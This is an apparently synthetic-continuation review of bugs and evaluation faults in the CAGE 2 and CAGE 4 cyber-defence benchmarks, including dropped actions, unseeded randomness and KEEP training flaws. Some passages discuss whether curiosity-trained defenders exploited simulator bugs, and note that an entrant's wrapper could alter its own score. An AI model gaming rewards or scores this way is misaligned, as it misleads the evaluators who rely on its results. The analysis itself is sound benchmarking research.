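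The winner came first because of its results against Meander. In the competition, five other entries did better against B-line at 100 steps. The fixes worsened the method's results against B-line, where it was already weaker, and barely changed its results against Meander.

The score of −15.993 does not come from a correct simulator either. Emerson and colleagues published their catalogue of simulator errors two years after the August fixes, and some of those errors were probably present in both versions. One is that the simulator falsely reported success for Remove, an action the winning agent relied on. Bates and colleagues measured the effect of only two fixes, and further fixes could raise or lower the score.

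### The suggestion about curious agents in CAGE 1

The idea that trained defenders exploited bugs comes from another part of the same paper. Bates and colleagues tested curiosity, a training technique that rewards an agent for reaching situations it cannot yet predict. A second neural network predicts the result of each action, and the trainer adds its prediction error to the reward. An agent trained this way tries more unusual things, so it seems more likely to find a bug that increases its reward.

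On the fixed code, curiosity made the winner's method worse. Its average score at 100 steps fell from −15.993 to −18.127 against B-line and from −16.996 to −18.967 against Meander. The drop needed explaining because curiosity had helped both the winner of CAGE 1 and the third-placed entry in CAGE 2.

Bates and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The baseline may already have learned every strategy within its reach, and the greedy decoy rule may have left less to explore. They also suggest that the fixes may have ruled out the unorthodox strategies that exploited bugs in CAGE 1, but they don't name a bug or a strategy. The August fixes were to CAGE 2, so this explanation requires that CAGE 1 had the same or similar errors. That is plausible because the two challenges share a network layout, but the paper does not show it.

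*Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley and Highnam, 2024) is the CAGE 1 winners' own account, first presented in 2022. It reports that curiosity improved the reward of their B-line specialist "by nearly double". Foley and Highnam attribute the gain to better exploration when the attacker behaves randomly and actions sometimes fail, and to strategies that generalize better. They mention no simulator bug and describe no strange behavior, but their results are average scores, which would not show such behavior. The team's code page, the Alan Turing Institute's *cage-challenge-1-public*, also credits curiosity with substantial gains where rewards are sparse and does not mention bugs.

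These sources contain no direct evidence that the CAGE 1 winner used a defect. Foley and Highnam released their trained models, so anyone can replay them to check.

### The search for unintended behavior in CAGE 2

The third-placed team in CAGE 2, which included several of the same people, did check its agents for unintended objectives. In *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, Foley, Wang and colleagues (2023) hid one type of information at a time from their trained defenders and measured how far their scores fell. The average score of their Meander specialist fell to −781.23 without information on the attacker's access to machines, and to −44.70, about 2.5 times its normal loss, without information on scans. They take the importance of access information as a sign that the agents have learned to remove attackers.

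The test shows that the policies respond to intrusions. It could not rule out that they use a bug, because a defender that benefits from a failing exploit on User 3 would still need to know where the attacker is. It also does not isolate the effect of the faulty first observation, because the researchers removed the scan information from every step.

Their training curves are more suggestive. In the best episodes of the agents trained with curiosity, the loss leveled off at about 9 points, then dropped suddenly to about 1. The agent trained without curiosity never made that improvement. Such a sudden improvement usually means that an agent has found a new strategy. The strategy may have been legitimate, such as a well-placed decoy that B-line kept attacking. Foley and colleagues do not describe what changed. They found that curiosity gave no benefit against Meander.

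Bates and colleagues checked for a different kind of exploit. They gave the defender a bonus for every step that would normally carry no penalty, which might have led it to avoid looking for intruders. They report that it did not game the reward in this way. This is mild evidence against one form of cheating on the fixed code, but it doesn't show whether earlier agents used the bugs.

Curiosity helped two teams before the fixes but did not help afterward. This would be expected if curious agents had been exploiting the bugs, but the later experiment also used a different agent, with the greedy decoy rule built in. A fair test would train that agent with and without curiosity on both versions of the simulator. Bates and colleagues ran three of these four combinations, leaving out training with curiosity on the old code. Each of their experiments took about 24 hours.

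## Actions that CAGE 4 discards without an error and still charges for

The most damaging problem documented in CAGE 4 is that it drops an action without an error if the defender sends it for an agent that is still busy with its previous one. If the dropped action is a Restore, the team still loses a point.

Almost all measurements of this problem come from a November 2026 preprint by Rice and colleagues, which audits CAGE 4 and its two public defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. KEEP uses a neural network that works on a graph of machines, files and connections. H-MARL Expert uses a top-level rule to assign each decision to one of several trained sub-policies.

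Rice and colleagues began the audit by checking that the published scores could be reproduced. They fixed every software version in a container, ran the released weights and repeated the scoring with four seeds. KEEP averaged −191.34, with a 95% interval from −202.61 to −180.07, and H-MARL Expert averaged −131.34, with an interval from −140.61 to −122.08. The published scores, −193.68 for KEEP and −129.53 for H-MARL Expert, lie within these intervals.

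They ran each version of a defender on the same 100 episodes so that they could compare two versions episode by episode. The unmodified KEEP scored −187.32 and the unmodified H-MARL Expert −136.43, slightly different from the four-seed averages because each score comes from a single run. Besides the rewards, they logged the action that the simulator carried out at every step and, in the experiments on the released policies, the action that the policy had selected.

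The audit covers one simulator and two defenders. Both defenders already avoid sending actions to busy agents, so Rice and colleagues measured the problem by switching that protection off. They did not test a defender that uses the observation the organizers document, although that kind of defender is the most exposed to the problem. They disclose that a language model helped write the text and analysis scripts, and they report correcting two mistakes in their measuring code. They have released the episode records and a command that recomputes the figures. Readers can check part of the account against the official documentation, but the finding that dropped Restores are still penalized rests on the researchers' reading of the code and their own tests.

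### How an action disappears

In CAGE 2 every action takes one step. In CAGE 4, according to TTCP's README, Restore takes five steps, Remove three, Analyse and DeployDecoy two each, and blocking or allowing traffic one. An agent cannot cancel an action. The simulator accepts an action for every agent at every step, although the README's wording suggests that it prompts an agent only after the agent's previous action has finished.

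Rice and colleagues describe what the controller, the part of CybORG that runs each step, does with these actions:

1. It collects one action per agent. If the program running the simulation has supplied one, the controller takes that. Otherwise it asks the agent's own code.
2. It checks whether the action is valid. An invalid action produces an error.
3. It looks up whether the agent already has an action in progress. If the agent is idle, the controller stores the new action and starts it. If the agent is busy, the code contains no instruction at all, so the new action neither waits in a queue nor produces an error.
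4. It calculates the penalties for events in the network, then subtracts one point for every Restore that the calling program supplied, whether or not it stored that Restore in the previous stage.

The official reference page for this code, TTCP's *SimulationController*, lists action queues, dropped actions and a record of actions in progress. Its one-line descriptions do not connect the queues or the dropped actions with busy agents.

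Suppose an agent guards two compromised machines, A and B. It sends Restore for A at step 10 and for B at step 12. At every other step it sends Sleep, which does nothing.

| Step | Policy sends | What happens | Official record shows | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Restore A | Restore of A starts | Sleep | 1 |
| 11 | Sleep | Restore of A continues | Sleep | 0 |
| 12 | Restore B | CAGE 4 drops the action | Sleep | 1 |
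| 13 | Sleep | Restore of A continues | Sleep | 0 |
| 14 | Sleep | Restore of A finishes | Restore A | 0 |
| 15 | (agent is idle again) | B is still compromised | | |

The team has lost two points and restored one machine. If the policy had waited until step 15 to order the Restore of B, the team would have lost the same two points and restored both machines by step 19. If the policy had repeated the order for B at every step from 12 until the controller accepted it at step 15, the team would have lost five points for two Restores.

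The record looks the same at step 12 whether the policy sent a Restore or no action. Only the reward for that step reveals the dropped action, and the official script does not save that reward. This may be why the penalty went unnoticed for so long. Finding it requires counting both the actions sent and the actions carried out.

A dropped action can also lose the team more points than its charge if the policy treats it as successful. In the example, a policy that marks B as clean at step 12 leaves the intruder there indefinitely. A single disruption can lose the team ten points, so leaving the intruder in place for even a few steps can outweigh many Restore charges.

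### What the agent can see

An agent can detect that it is busy from the success flag in its raw observation, which reads "in progress" until the current action finishes. The flag describes that action and doesn't directly show that a later one was dropped, but an agent can use it to avoid sending actions while it is busy.

Most trained agents never receive the raw observation, because a wrapper first turns it into a list of numbers. The list in TTCP's README contains the mission phase, the state of the firewalls, the alerts on each machine and the messages from other agents, but not whether the agent is busy. Rice and colleagues found that all three of the challenge's wrappers that produce such a list leave out the busy flag. One of them, EnterpriseMAE, is the default in the submission template that TTCP (2024) gave to entrants, so a team that filled in the template and changed nothing else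 entered agents that could not see whether they were busy.

Such a team could still have used the action durations in the README to write a few lines of code that count the steps and delay the next action until the agent is free, but someone has to realize that this is necessary. A policy that receives only the current observation cannot count the steps itself, because the observation can be identical whether the agent is busy or idle.

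Both public defenders account for this. KEEP bypasses EnterpriseMAE to read the controller's latest raw observation, and its policy picks no action for a busy agent. H-MARL Expert builds on a fourth wrapper, which passes the raw observation through, and it blocks every action except Sleep while an agent is busy.

### The charge that the reward tables leave out

The reward tables in TTCP's README cover only problems for users and disruptions by the attacker. They omit the penalty for Restore that Rice and colleagues found in the code, where a comment describes it as a flat penalty for the machine's downtime. Restore is the only defender action with such a penalty.

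They tested the penalty by sending four Restores for an agent that was already restoring a machine. Each one took a point off the score, whether they called the controller directly or used one of the official wrappers, and none changed what the simulator carried out. They also checked two ordinary KEEP episodes, in which the penalty matched the number of Restores.

Rice and colleagues note that the paper that introduced H-MARL Expert already mentions that defenders lose points for actions such as Restore. CAGE 2 has the same one-point penalty and documents it, and there it was the only thing that discouraged restoring. CAGE 4 also penalizes the team when users cannot work on a machine that is being restored, so the flat penalty in effect counts the same downtime twice. It may be left over from the earlier challenge.

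The penalty for each Restore is small, but together these penalties make up a surprisingly large part of the published scores. KEEP sends an average of 77.46 Restores per episode, and the penalties for them account for 41.4% of its loss. For H-MARL Expert, the share is 27.3%.

| | Total loss | Restore charge | All other penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | 187.32 | 77.46 | 109.86 |
| H-MARL Expert | 136.43 | 37.20 | 99.23 |
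| Difference | 50.89 | 40.26 | 10.63 |

About four fifths of H-MARL Expert's lead, 40.3 of 50.89 points, thus comes from how often the two defenders restore machines. The other penalties, which reflect how well the users could work and how often the attacker succeeded, differ by 10.6 points. That difference could be due to chance, since Rice and colleagues saw two runs of the same KEEP policy differ by up to 14.9 points on the same episodes.

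H-MARL Expert's lead may still reflect a better defense, because achieving the same protection with half as many Restores is an improvement if restoring a machine has a real downside. Nor do the scores show that the two defenders protect the network equally well. Both policies learned with the charge in place, and without it they might have restored more often and had different losses elsewhere. But a reader who knows only the README would assume that the whole 50.89 points had to do with users and attackers.

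The omission probably matters less for trained defenders than for others. The training reward already includes the penalty, so a policy can learn that restoring lowers the reward even if its developers don't know about the penalty. Someone who writes rules by hand, or who describes the penalties to a language model, relies on the documentation and will understate the penalty for Restore.

A defender's score also depends on how it is connected to the simulator, because the controller adds up penalties only for actions that the calling program supplies. If the simulator gets actions from the agent's own code instead, Restores carry no penalty. KEEP's score could therefore differ by about 77 points between the two setups, with the same policy and no difference in the network.

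### The two public defenders without their busy checks

To measure how much the protection in KEEP and H-MARL Expert helps, Rice and colleagues turned it off and scored the released weights again. In KEEP, they did this with one line of code that reports every agent as idle. The policy then picks an action for every agent at every step, and the controller discards any action sent to a busy agent.

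| Average per episode | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the busy check | −187.32 | −136.43 |
| Score without it | −286.90 | −282.41 |
| Points lost | 99.58 | 145.98 |
| Additional Restores sent | 103.45 | 145.98 |
| Loss not explained by the charge | −3.87 | 0.00 |

KEEP loses 99.58 points (interval 82.74 to 115.41) and does worse in 92 of the 100 episodes. The additional Restore penalties total 103.45 points, slightly more than the loss itself. Subtracting them leaves a loss of −3.87 points (interval −19.49 to 10.55), so there is no sign that the defender protected the network any better or worse. KEEP also loses between about 82 and 155 points against nine other attackers.

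Without H-MARL Expert's protection, the simulator carried out exactly the same actions at every step of all 100 episodes, and the machines, users and attacker behaved as before. The score still fell from −136.43 to −282.41. The entire difference is the penalty for 145.98 Restores per episode that never ran. KEEP's episodes did not match with and without its check because the check skips the random draw for a busy agent. Switching it off shifts all the later draws, which changes the policy's later choices.

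The figures also suggest that the policy repeats a Restore order at every step until the first Restore has finished, which would explain why a well-trained policy wastes so many orders. The five agents of H-MARL Expert are busy for about 1,308 of their 2,500 combined steps per episode. Each Restore keeps an agent busy for four steps after the one in which it starts, so 37.2 Restores account for about 149 of these busy steps, almost the same as the 146 dropped Restores. The wrapper of H-MARL Expert keeps showing an alert until a recovery action has dealt with it, so the policy would keep seeing the same reason to restore the machine. Without the check, it would lose nearly five points for each Restore that runs, instead of one.

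The two defenders would also look almost equally good without the checks, which widen the gap between their scores from 4.49 points to 50.89. These few lines of wrapper code therefore affect the comparison about as much as everything the two policies learned.

These experiments do not show how much a defender without a check loses in general, because both policies were trained with their checks on and had never had to choose an action for a busy agent. A policy that meets the penalty during training might send fewer useless Restores. However, versions of KEEP that Rice and colleagues trained without the check for a fairly short time still sent more than 100 Restores per episode to busy agents, which is some evidence that a policy would not learn this quickly. A defender that rarely uses Restore would lose few points to this penalty even without a check.

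Orders from outside the policy bypass these checks. Rice and colleagues found this with a scripted supervisor that has access to the intruders' locations and overrides the defender with Restores. When they restricted it to idle agents, the average score improved by 25.3 points with KEEP and 27.6 with H-MARL Expert. The charge accounted for 11.9 and 20.6 of those points, respectively.

### A language-model defender that kept acting

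*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) contains the clearest published case of a defender that acts while busy. In the study, commercial language models play one or all of the five defenders in CAGE 4. At each step, the model receives a short plain-language description of the network and replies with an action and a reason for it.

Their description includes the status of the last action, so the model, unlike an agent behind EnterpriseMAE, can tell that an action is in progress. But they left Sleep out of the prompt's list of actions to keep the agent active, so the model had to choose another action regardless of the status. The agent slept only when their software could not interpret the model's reply.

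Castro and colleagues then examined the reasons o3-mini gave during a single episode alongside four KEEP agents. They sorted 499 reasons into four clusters by similarity. In one cluster of 101, the model typically writes that a decoy is still being set up and orders an Analyse to make sure it is working. Setting up a decoy takes two steps, and the controller drops an Analyse sent in the second step because the agent is still busy.

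Rice and colleagues drew this conclusion. Castro and colleagues do not mention dropped actions, and nobody has published a count of them for this episode. Some reasons in the cluster may not correspond to a dropped action, but the total could also be higher than 101. If an agent sends a two-step action at every step, CAGE 4 drops every second one, or about 250 in an episode of this length.

Another cluster contains 93 reasons in which the model responds to a visibly failed action and investigates the cause. The model evidently reacts to errors when it receives them, but a dropped Analyse returns no error.

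The dropped actions probably lowered this defender's score only slightly. Only dropped Restores are penalized, and the model avoided Restore, which its prompt described as disruptive to users. A dropped Analyse has the same effect on the network as a Sleep. Castro and colleagues report that a team made up entirely of GPT-4o-mini agents averaged −2547.2 across several attackers, while a team of KEEP agents that they had retrained averaged −493. If GPT-4o-mini also avoided Restore, dropped actions can explain very little of that gap. Castro and colleagues attribute the models' poor performance to misread messages and to the models having been neither trained on CAGE 4 nor told how it calculates rewards.

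The problem may have had a larger effect on how Castro and colleagues interpreted the defenders' behavior. They describe KEEP as passive because it relied heavily on Monitor, Sleep and Remove and tended to return to Sleep after nearly every other action. Rice and colleagues point out that Sleep is not among the actions KEEP can choose. The counts most likely come from the simulator's record, which shows a Sleep for every step an agent spends waiting for an action to finish. An agent that restores one machine after another without a pause would show four Sleeps for every Restore, so KEEP's Sleeps are poor evidence that it is passive.

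Castro and colleagues came close to identifying the problem. They suggest that describing Sleep in the prompt and explaining when to use it could help the agent while actions are in progress. They had also reserved one bit of the messages between agents to indicate that the sender was busy.

### A defect, a design choice or missing documentation?

The maintainers regard dropping actions as intended behavior. According to Rice and colleagues, the leader of the challenge explained in a public discussion in April 2024 that the simulator ignores additional actions while a defender is carrying one out. This is consistent with the README, which requires agents to wait. It is also a reasonable simplification, because the people reinstalling a server cannot start three other jobs at the same time. Attackers must follow the same rule, and the standard attacker checks whether it is busy and sleeps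 if so.

The absence of any signal is harder to defend. The README gives the rule but not the consequence of breaking it, and the documented observation omits the one fact an agent needs to comply. The missing entry in the reward tables is a similar fault. The organizers could fix both of these gaps in the documentation and interface without changing what happens in the simulated network.

Deducting a point for a Restore that never runs is the closest of these behaviors to a defect. If the point represents the machine's downtime, according to the comment in the code, a dropped Restore should lose nothing, because it takes no machine out of service. The deduction is also hard to justify as a penalty for breaking the rule about waiting, because a dropped Remove or Analyse loses no points. More likely, the code adds up the deductions for the actions it receives, and nobody considered that some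 of them would not run. The maintainers' known statements address the dropped actions but not this deduction.

Rice and colleagues propose that the simulator should return an error when it rejects an action sent to a busy agent, include the busy flag in the documented observation, and charge only for Restores that it accepts. Charging only for accepted Restores would raise the scores of defenders that send actions to busy agents. It would not change the scores of KEEP and H-MARL Expert, since neither does this.

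Dropped actions therefore lower the scores of defenders whose developers did not know about the problem, whereas an exploit that wrongly fails in CAGE 2 raises defenders' scores. A policy cannot use dropped actions to inflate its score, because they never stop an attacker or earn a point.

It can still distort a comparison. A new method without a busy check may lose to KEEP by 100 points while protecting the network just as well, and its developers would have no obvious way to find out why. If they later add a check as part of a larger redesign, the score may rise by 100 points, and people will attribute the gain to the redesign as a whole.

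## Missing random seeds and other faults in evaluation and training code

A defender's CAGE 4 score can change by more than ten points even when the defender and the simulator are unchanged, because much of an episode is random and the official scoring script makes only part of that randomness repeatable. KEEP's evaluation and training code has related faults that reduce the number of different networks a run covers, and the output does not show this.

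### Where the randomness comes from

A random number generator always produces the same sequence from the same seed. CAGE 4 and its defenders use several generators, so repeating a run exactly requires seeding all of them.

The simulator in TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* first generates a random network. According to the README, each zone gets one to six servers and three to ten user machines, and each machine runs one to five services. The attacker starts on a random machine in the undefended contractor network and chooses its actions using a table of probabilities. For example, once the standard attacker has root on a machine in a subnet it hasn't yet explored, it goes on exploring half the time and otherwise disrupts or degrades the machine. The simulated users also choose their work at random. About 1% of their actions raise a false alarm, and occasionally a user opens a phishing email and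 lets the attacker in.

Most trained defenders add randomness of their own. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) describes a network that gives every possible action on every machine a probability. KEEP, from the same team, draws its action from those probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2024) describes the same kind of sampling in the sub-policies of H-MARL Expert.

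Training is also random, because the weights start from random values and the policy learns from whichever episodes and actions are sampled. Seeding the evaluation does not remove this randomness.

The official script seeds the simulator, which covers the network, the attacker and the users, but not the defender's sampling, so the same command gives a different score each time. Rice and colleagues ran one two-episode test of KEEP twice and got −196.5 and −181. After they added a seed for the policy, a two-episode run gave the same result on two machines, down to the last printed digit. They estimate that fixing the official script would take one line of code.

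Two episodes with the same simulator seed use the same sequence of random numbers, but their events can still differ. If KEEP restores a different machine at step 3 in one of them, the attacker has different machines to choose from at step 4, and the episodes soon share little beyond the starting network.

According to an open report on the challenge's issue tracker, CybORG's function for setting a new seed doesn't reach the random number generators that some objects copied when they were created. Rice and colleagues build a new environment for every episode, and their repeated runs match exactly, but reseeding an existing environment may not reproduce a run. Stratosphere's *NetSecGame v0.2.0*, a release of another network-security simulator, added resets from a seed and tests for them.

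### How much of a KEEP score is the luck of the draw

To measure the effect of the missing seed, Rice and colleagues scored KEEP on the same 100 episodes four times, changing only the seed of the policy's sampling. This gives four scores for each episode, and their variance has two parts. Write w for the typical spread among the four scores of one episode, and b for the spread among the episodes' true averages, which reflects how hard each starting situation is. Then

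w² = the variance of an episode's four scores, averaged over the 100 episodes

b² = the variance of the 100 episode averages − w²/4

share due to sampling = w² / (w² + b²)

The formula for b² subtracts w²/4 because an average of four noisy scores still contains a quarter of the noise variance. Against the standard attacker, w is 59.39 points and b is 21.03, so the share is 3,527 / (3,527 + 442), or 88.9%.

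That percentage covers everything that follows from a different draw, including the later actions of the attacker and the users, so it doesn't measure how erratic KEEP's choices are. Rice and colleagues therefore call it the closed-loop response to the policy's sampling. It is safer to conclude that fixing the simulator's seed removes only about a ninth of the variance in an episode's score. The small value of b also means that KEEP's average result differs little from one random network to another, which is a good sign for a method that King and colleagues designed to cope with changing networks.

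The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 71.6% to 99.8%, because a few episodes dominate it. The standard deviation of the four scores is 36.5 points in the median episode but 335.4 in the most variable one. Without the five most variable episodes, the share falls to 72.0%. The share for H-MARL Expert is 83.1% over six runs, but those runs reseeded more generators than the KEEP runs, so the two shares are not strictly comparable.

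By the same figures, the score for a single episode has a standard deviation of √(59.39² + 21.03²), about 63 points. A published score that averages 100 episodes has a standard error of a tenth of that, about 6.3 points.

The first two entries on the CAGE 4 leaderboard scored −113.81 and −118.46, a gap of 4.65 points. If both vary as much as KEEP does, their difference has a standard error of √2 × 6.3, or 8.9 points, so the gap is too small to tell which defender is better. Each entry would have needed about 1,400 episodes for a gap this size to reach the edge of a 95% interval.

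The assumption that the two leading entries vary as much as KEEP is a guess, because the leaderboard doesn't list standard deviations. The script prints one when entrants run it, but according to TTCP, the leaderboard takes only the mean. Better defenders may well be more consistent, and H-MARL Expert's episodes have a standard deviation of about 50 points, compared with 63 for KEEP. But for the 4.65-point gap between the two leading entries to be distinguishable from chance, they would need standard deviations below about 17 points per episode, a third of H-MARL Expert's. This objection doesn't apply to the 50.89-point gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert, which is more than six times its standard error.

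Scores vary even between runs of the same policy. KEEP's four runs averaged −183.51, −187.32, −196.09 and −198.44, a difference of 14.9 points between the best and the worst. The best run scored higher than the worst in only 52 of the 100 episodes, so a few very bad episodes produced most of the gap. In another pair, one run won 66 of the 100 episodes. Under a sign test, which considers only how often each side wins, that would normally count as a significant difference between two defenders.

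Scoring both defenders on the same 100 episodes removes only the variation in the starting situations. For two defenders like KEEP, this lowers the standard error of the difference only slightly, from about 8.9 points to about 8.4.

Scores are noisier against stronger attackers. Rice and colleagues wrote an attacker called Wrecker, which takes over machines faster than the standard one and concentrates on disrupting them. Against Wrecker, a 100-episode KEEP score has a standard error of 32.4 points. The researchers had been comparing their experiments on H-MARL Expert with a single unmodified run against Wrecker. When they repeated that run with other seeds, the original was the best of the six, 40.3 points above the average.

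### Sampling an action or taking the likeliest one

A defender that always picks the action with the highest probability, instead of sampling, has no randomness of its own. This "greedy" mode would be a very bad fix for the missing seed in KEEP because it greatly lowers the score. On the same 100 episodes, the released weights score −552.22 in greedy mode and −187.32 with sampling. Greedy scores also vary far more between episodes, with a standard deviation of 343.75 points.

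Rice and colleagues do not explain the drop. One plausible reason is that a greedy policy can get stuck. If its most likely action changes nothing, the next observation may look the same, so it picks that action again, whereas a sampling policy eventually picks another. KEEP was also trained while sampling its actions, which does not require its most likely action to be a good one to repeat.

Sampling and greedy play are both valid ways to evaluate a policy, but papers often do not state which one produced their scores. For this defender, switching between them changes the score by seven times the gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert. KEEP's published −193.68 must come from sampling, since greedy play gives a very different score.

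### Parallel evaluation that repeats the same episodes

KEEP's repository contains its own copy of the scoring script, which can spread the 100 episodes over several worker processes to save time. Rice and colleagues found that this option reuses scenarios:

1. The main process builds one environment per worker, all from the same seed argument.
2. It hands out the 100 episodes in rotation, each with a copy of one of these environments.
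3. Each worker resets its copy without giving it a new seed. The main process never runs its own environments, so the next copy starts from exactly the same point.

With 12 workers and no seed, a 100-episode run contains at most 12 different scenarios, each played eight or nine times. If a seed is set, all 12 environments are identical and the script plays one scenario 100 times. The user has no reason to suspect this, because the policy still samples its actions without a seed and all 100 scores differ.

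For KEEP against the standard attacker, the variance figures above imply that 12 scenarios give a standard error of √(21.03²/12 + 59.39²/100), or about 8.5 points instead of 6.3. With a single scenario it is about 22 points, although the usual calculation from the 100 scores would give about 6. Seeding the run, normally good practice, therefore makes this fault much worse. The fault doesn't favor high or low scores, since the repeated scenario may be easy or hard.

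No published score is known to have used this option. The organizers scored the leaderboard with their own script, and Rice and colleagues ran their evaluations without the option. They could not establish whether the score in KEEP's paper used it. Running with one worker avoids the problem.

According to a separate open report on the issue tracker, the organizers' script adds up the rewards returned by the entrant's own wrapper instead of the simulator's, so a wrapper could change its own defender's score. Rice and colleagues list this report but name no entry whose wrapper did this. A suspicious score would also be hard to check, because CybORG's function for showing each machine's share of the reward fails with an error.

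### KEEP's training program

In each update, KEEP's released training program runs 25 episodes in parallel and then adjusts the weights. Rice and colleagues read the code before retraining KEEP and found that the program does much less than it seems to.

All 25 environments share one seed, so they contain the same network. The program also repeats the mistake from the parallel evaluation by sending fresh copies of these unused environments to its workers at every update. Every training episode therefore starts from the same network layout, although CAGE 4 randomizes its networks to keep defenders from learning just one.

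Nobody seeds the workers' random number generators, so two training runs with identical settings diverge within the first updates, and no one can repeat a run.

A third fault wastes most of the computation. The program stores its experience in a buffer with five slots, one per agent, but fills the buffer by episode, so the learning step reads only the first five of the 25 episodes and the program discards the other 20.

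It is uncertain whether these faults affected the released KEEP weights, because nothing in the repository connects the weights to a particular training run. With its default settings, the program builds a network for choosing actions with 459,783 parameters, but the released one has 476,167, so at least one setting must have been different. The length of training is also unknown. Rice and colleagues report that the KEEP paper describes a million episodes of 100 steps, while the code defaults to 500,000 episodes of 500 steps and includes a comment that the policy stops improving after about 50,000.

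They mention a smaller fault in H-MARL Expert's code. An off-by-one error in the wrapper's time counter makes training stop at unpredictable points, but it does not affect the scores of the released weights.

### Retraining KEEP from scratch

For the retraining, Rice and colleagues seeded the workers, gave every update new networks and built the larger network. They left the buffer unrepaired and generated only the five episodes that the learning step reads, which gives it the same amount of experience in a fifth of the computing time. Training lasted 2,000 updates, the point at which no more improvement is expected, according to the comment in the code. They chose the seeds in numerical order and fixed that rule before they had seen most of the intermediate scores, so they could not pick the runs that were doing well.

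| Updates | Seed 4101 | Seed 4102 | Seed 4103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −482.58 | −354.73 | −423.98 |
| 800 | −336.11 | −341.08 | −399.40 |
| 1,200 | −371.37 | −286.33 | −360.14 |
| 1,600 | −360.36 | −223.98 | −221.64 |
| 2,000 (average of four scoring runs) | −316.72 | −218.71 | −189.97 |
| 95% interval at 2,000 | −339.08 to −294.35 | −234.04 to −203.38 | −192.39 to −187.56 |

The released weights average −191.34, with an interval from −202.61 to −180.07. Of three retrained defenders, one matches that average and the other two score 27.4 and 125.4 points lower. At 800 updates, the three ranked in the reverse of their final order, so stopping there and keeping the leader would have selected the defender that finished worst.

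The intervals in the table cover only the noise in scoring. The three final scores give a 95% interval of about −407 to −77 for the average result of this training procedure, so three seeds are far too few to say what a typical retraining of KEEP achieves. They show that the repaired program can reach the released score, and that chance in training can change the score by more than the difference between KEEP and H-MARL Expert. Part of the spread may come from how fast each run learns, since the first and third were still changing when training stopped.

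A retrained baseline is therefore a risky substitute for the released weights. A new defender that scores −200 would beat the first of these three by more than 100 points and lose to the third. A retrained baseline can also score close to the released weights by luck. The developers of Trident, a framework for attacking trained defenders, retrained KEEP and got −202.34, which is just inside the interval for the released weights.

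In one of two further experiments on the faults themselves, Rice and colleagues repeated the run with seed 4101 but kept the single network layout. This defender was slightly ahead of the one trained on varied networks at 400, 800, 1,200 and 1,600 updates, then finished 70.4 points behind it, at −387.12. Both runs' scores moved by about that much between checkpoints, so the final gap is weak evidence that the single layout does harm. It is more surprising that a defender trained on one network did comparably well on 100 others through 1,600 updates, which fits the claim by King and colleagues that their method generalizes.

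In the other experiment, the learning step used all 25 episodes, so after 400 updates it had used as many episodes as the original runs had after 2,000. The score on seed 4101 improved from −316.72 to −254.45, but the score on seed 4102 was −224.07, which is within the noise of the earlier result. These runs also made fewer and larger updates, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that change from the effect of using the discarded episodes. Both runs scored better at 300 updates than at 400, by 33 and 23 points. The choice of which checkpoint to release can therefore matter as much as some of the faults, and KEEP's repository does not record how its developers chose theirs.

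### More training for the released weights

Rice and colleagues also trained the released KEEP weights further against two harsher attackers, three times each. They scored every result with three policy seeds and compared it with the original weights' score against the same attacker.

Against a milder version of Wrecker, the scores of the three continued defenders changed by −52.1, +69.8 and −124.2 points on average. Each defender's change had the same sign in all three scoring runs, so the differences come from training and not from scoring. A researcher who ran this experiment once could have reported either that extra training helps or that it hurts, and carefully re-evaluating the same weights would not have revealed the mistake.

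Against the full Wrecker, average scores improved by 72.4, 109.3 and 25.5 points in the three runs. Training against that attacker may have helped, but the scoring noise is too large to tell whether the runs differ.

### Training with and without the busy check

KEEP's check for busy agents affects training as well as scoring. With the check, the trainer stores nothing while an agent is busy and adds the rewards from those steps to the agent's next decision. If an agent starts a Restore at step 10 and the attacker disrupts a server at step 12, the penalty counts toward the agent's decision at step 15. The standard method for actions that take time would assign it to the decision at step 10. Without the check, every step counts as a decision with its own reward, and the policy receives the penalty for each dropped Restore immediately.

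Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch both ways with four seeds. For each seed, the two runs started from identical weights and used the same series of networks. The table gives scores with the check switched on for both, so that penalties for dropped Restores do not distort the comparison.

| Updates | Trained with the check | Trained without it | Average lead with the check | Range over four seeds |
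|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2210.5 | −997.7 | −1212.8 | −1654.0 to −454.4 |
| 200 | −718.2 | −863.7 | 145.4 | 80.9 to 212.3 |
| 300 | −538.9 | −703.7 | 164.8 | 62.6 to 271.3 |
| 400 | −457.8 | −707.6 | 249.8 | 82.1 to 460.0 |

After 100 updates, the defender trained without the check scores higher than the one trained with it for all four seeds, but from 200 updates on it scores lower for all four. The gap remains when the check is switched on for scoring, so the policies themselves must be worse, not just penalized more heavily.

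The agreement among the four pairs is limited evidence, because all four would point the same way one time in eight even if the check made no difference. The agreement at 200, 300 and 400 updates comes from the same four pairs, so it doesn't count as three separate confirmations. The size of the lead adds some support. The 95% interval across the seeds runs from 38.6 to 252.2 points at 200 updates, but widens to −0.4 to 500.0 by 400 updates. The results make it likely that the check helps KEEP fairly early in training, but they don't establish by how much.

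These results don't show how the two groups would compare when fully trained. At 400 updates, even the better group was 266.5 points short of the released weights, and Rice and colleagues continued only runs that used the check. The defenders trained without it might have caught up with more training, as the others did after the first 100 updates.

The cause of the reversal is also unknown. Training without the check gives the policy more decisions to learn from, about 500 per agent per episode compared with 351.5 at 400 updates, which might explain the faster start. But it also changes which decision a penalty is assigned to and how strongly the trainer discounts later rewards. Rice and colleagues suggest training a version that keeps the check and credits each reward to the action running at the time, which would separate the effect of skipping busy steps from that of misplaced credit.

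## Published comparison tables and what their numbers leave out

KEEP, the defender that most later papers use as a baseline, came fifth of 14 entries in CAGE 4. According to Rice and colleagues, none of the four entries above it released code or weights. H-MARL Expert appeared after the competition, and its score of −129.53 would have put it third. Researchers compare new defenders with KEEP and H-MARL Expert because they are the ones anyone can run.

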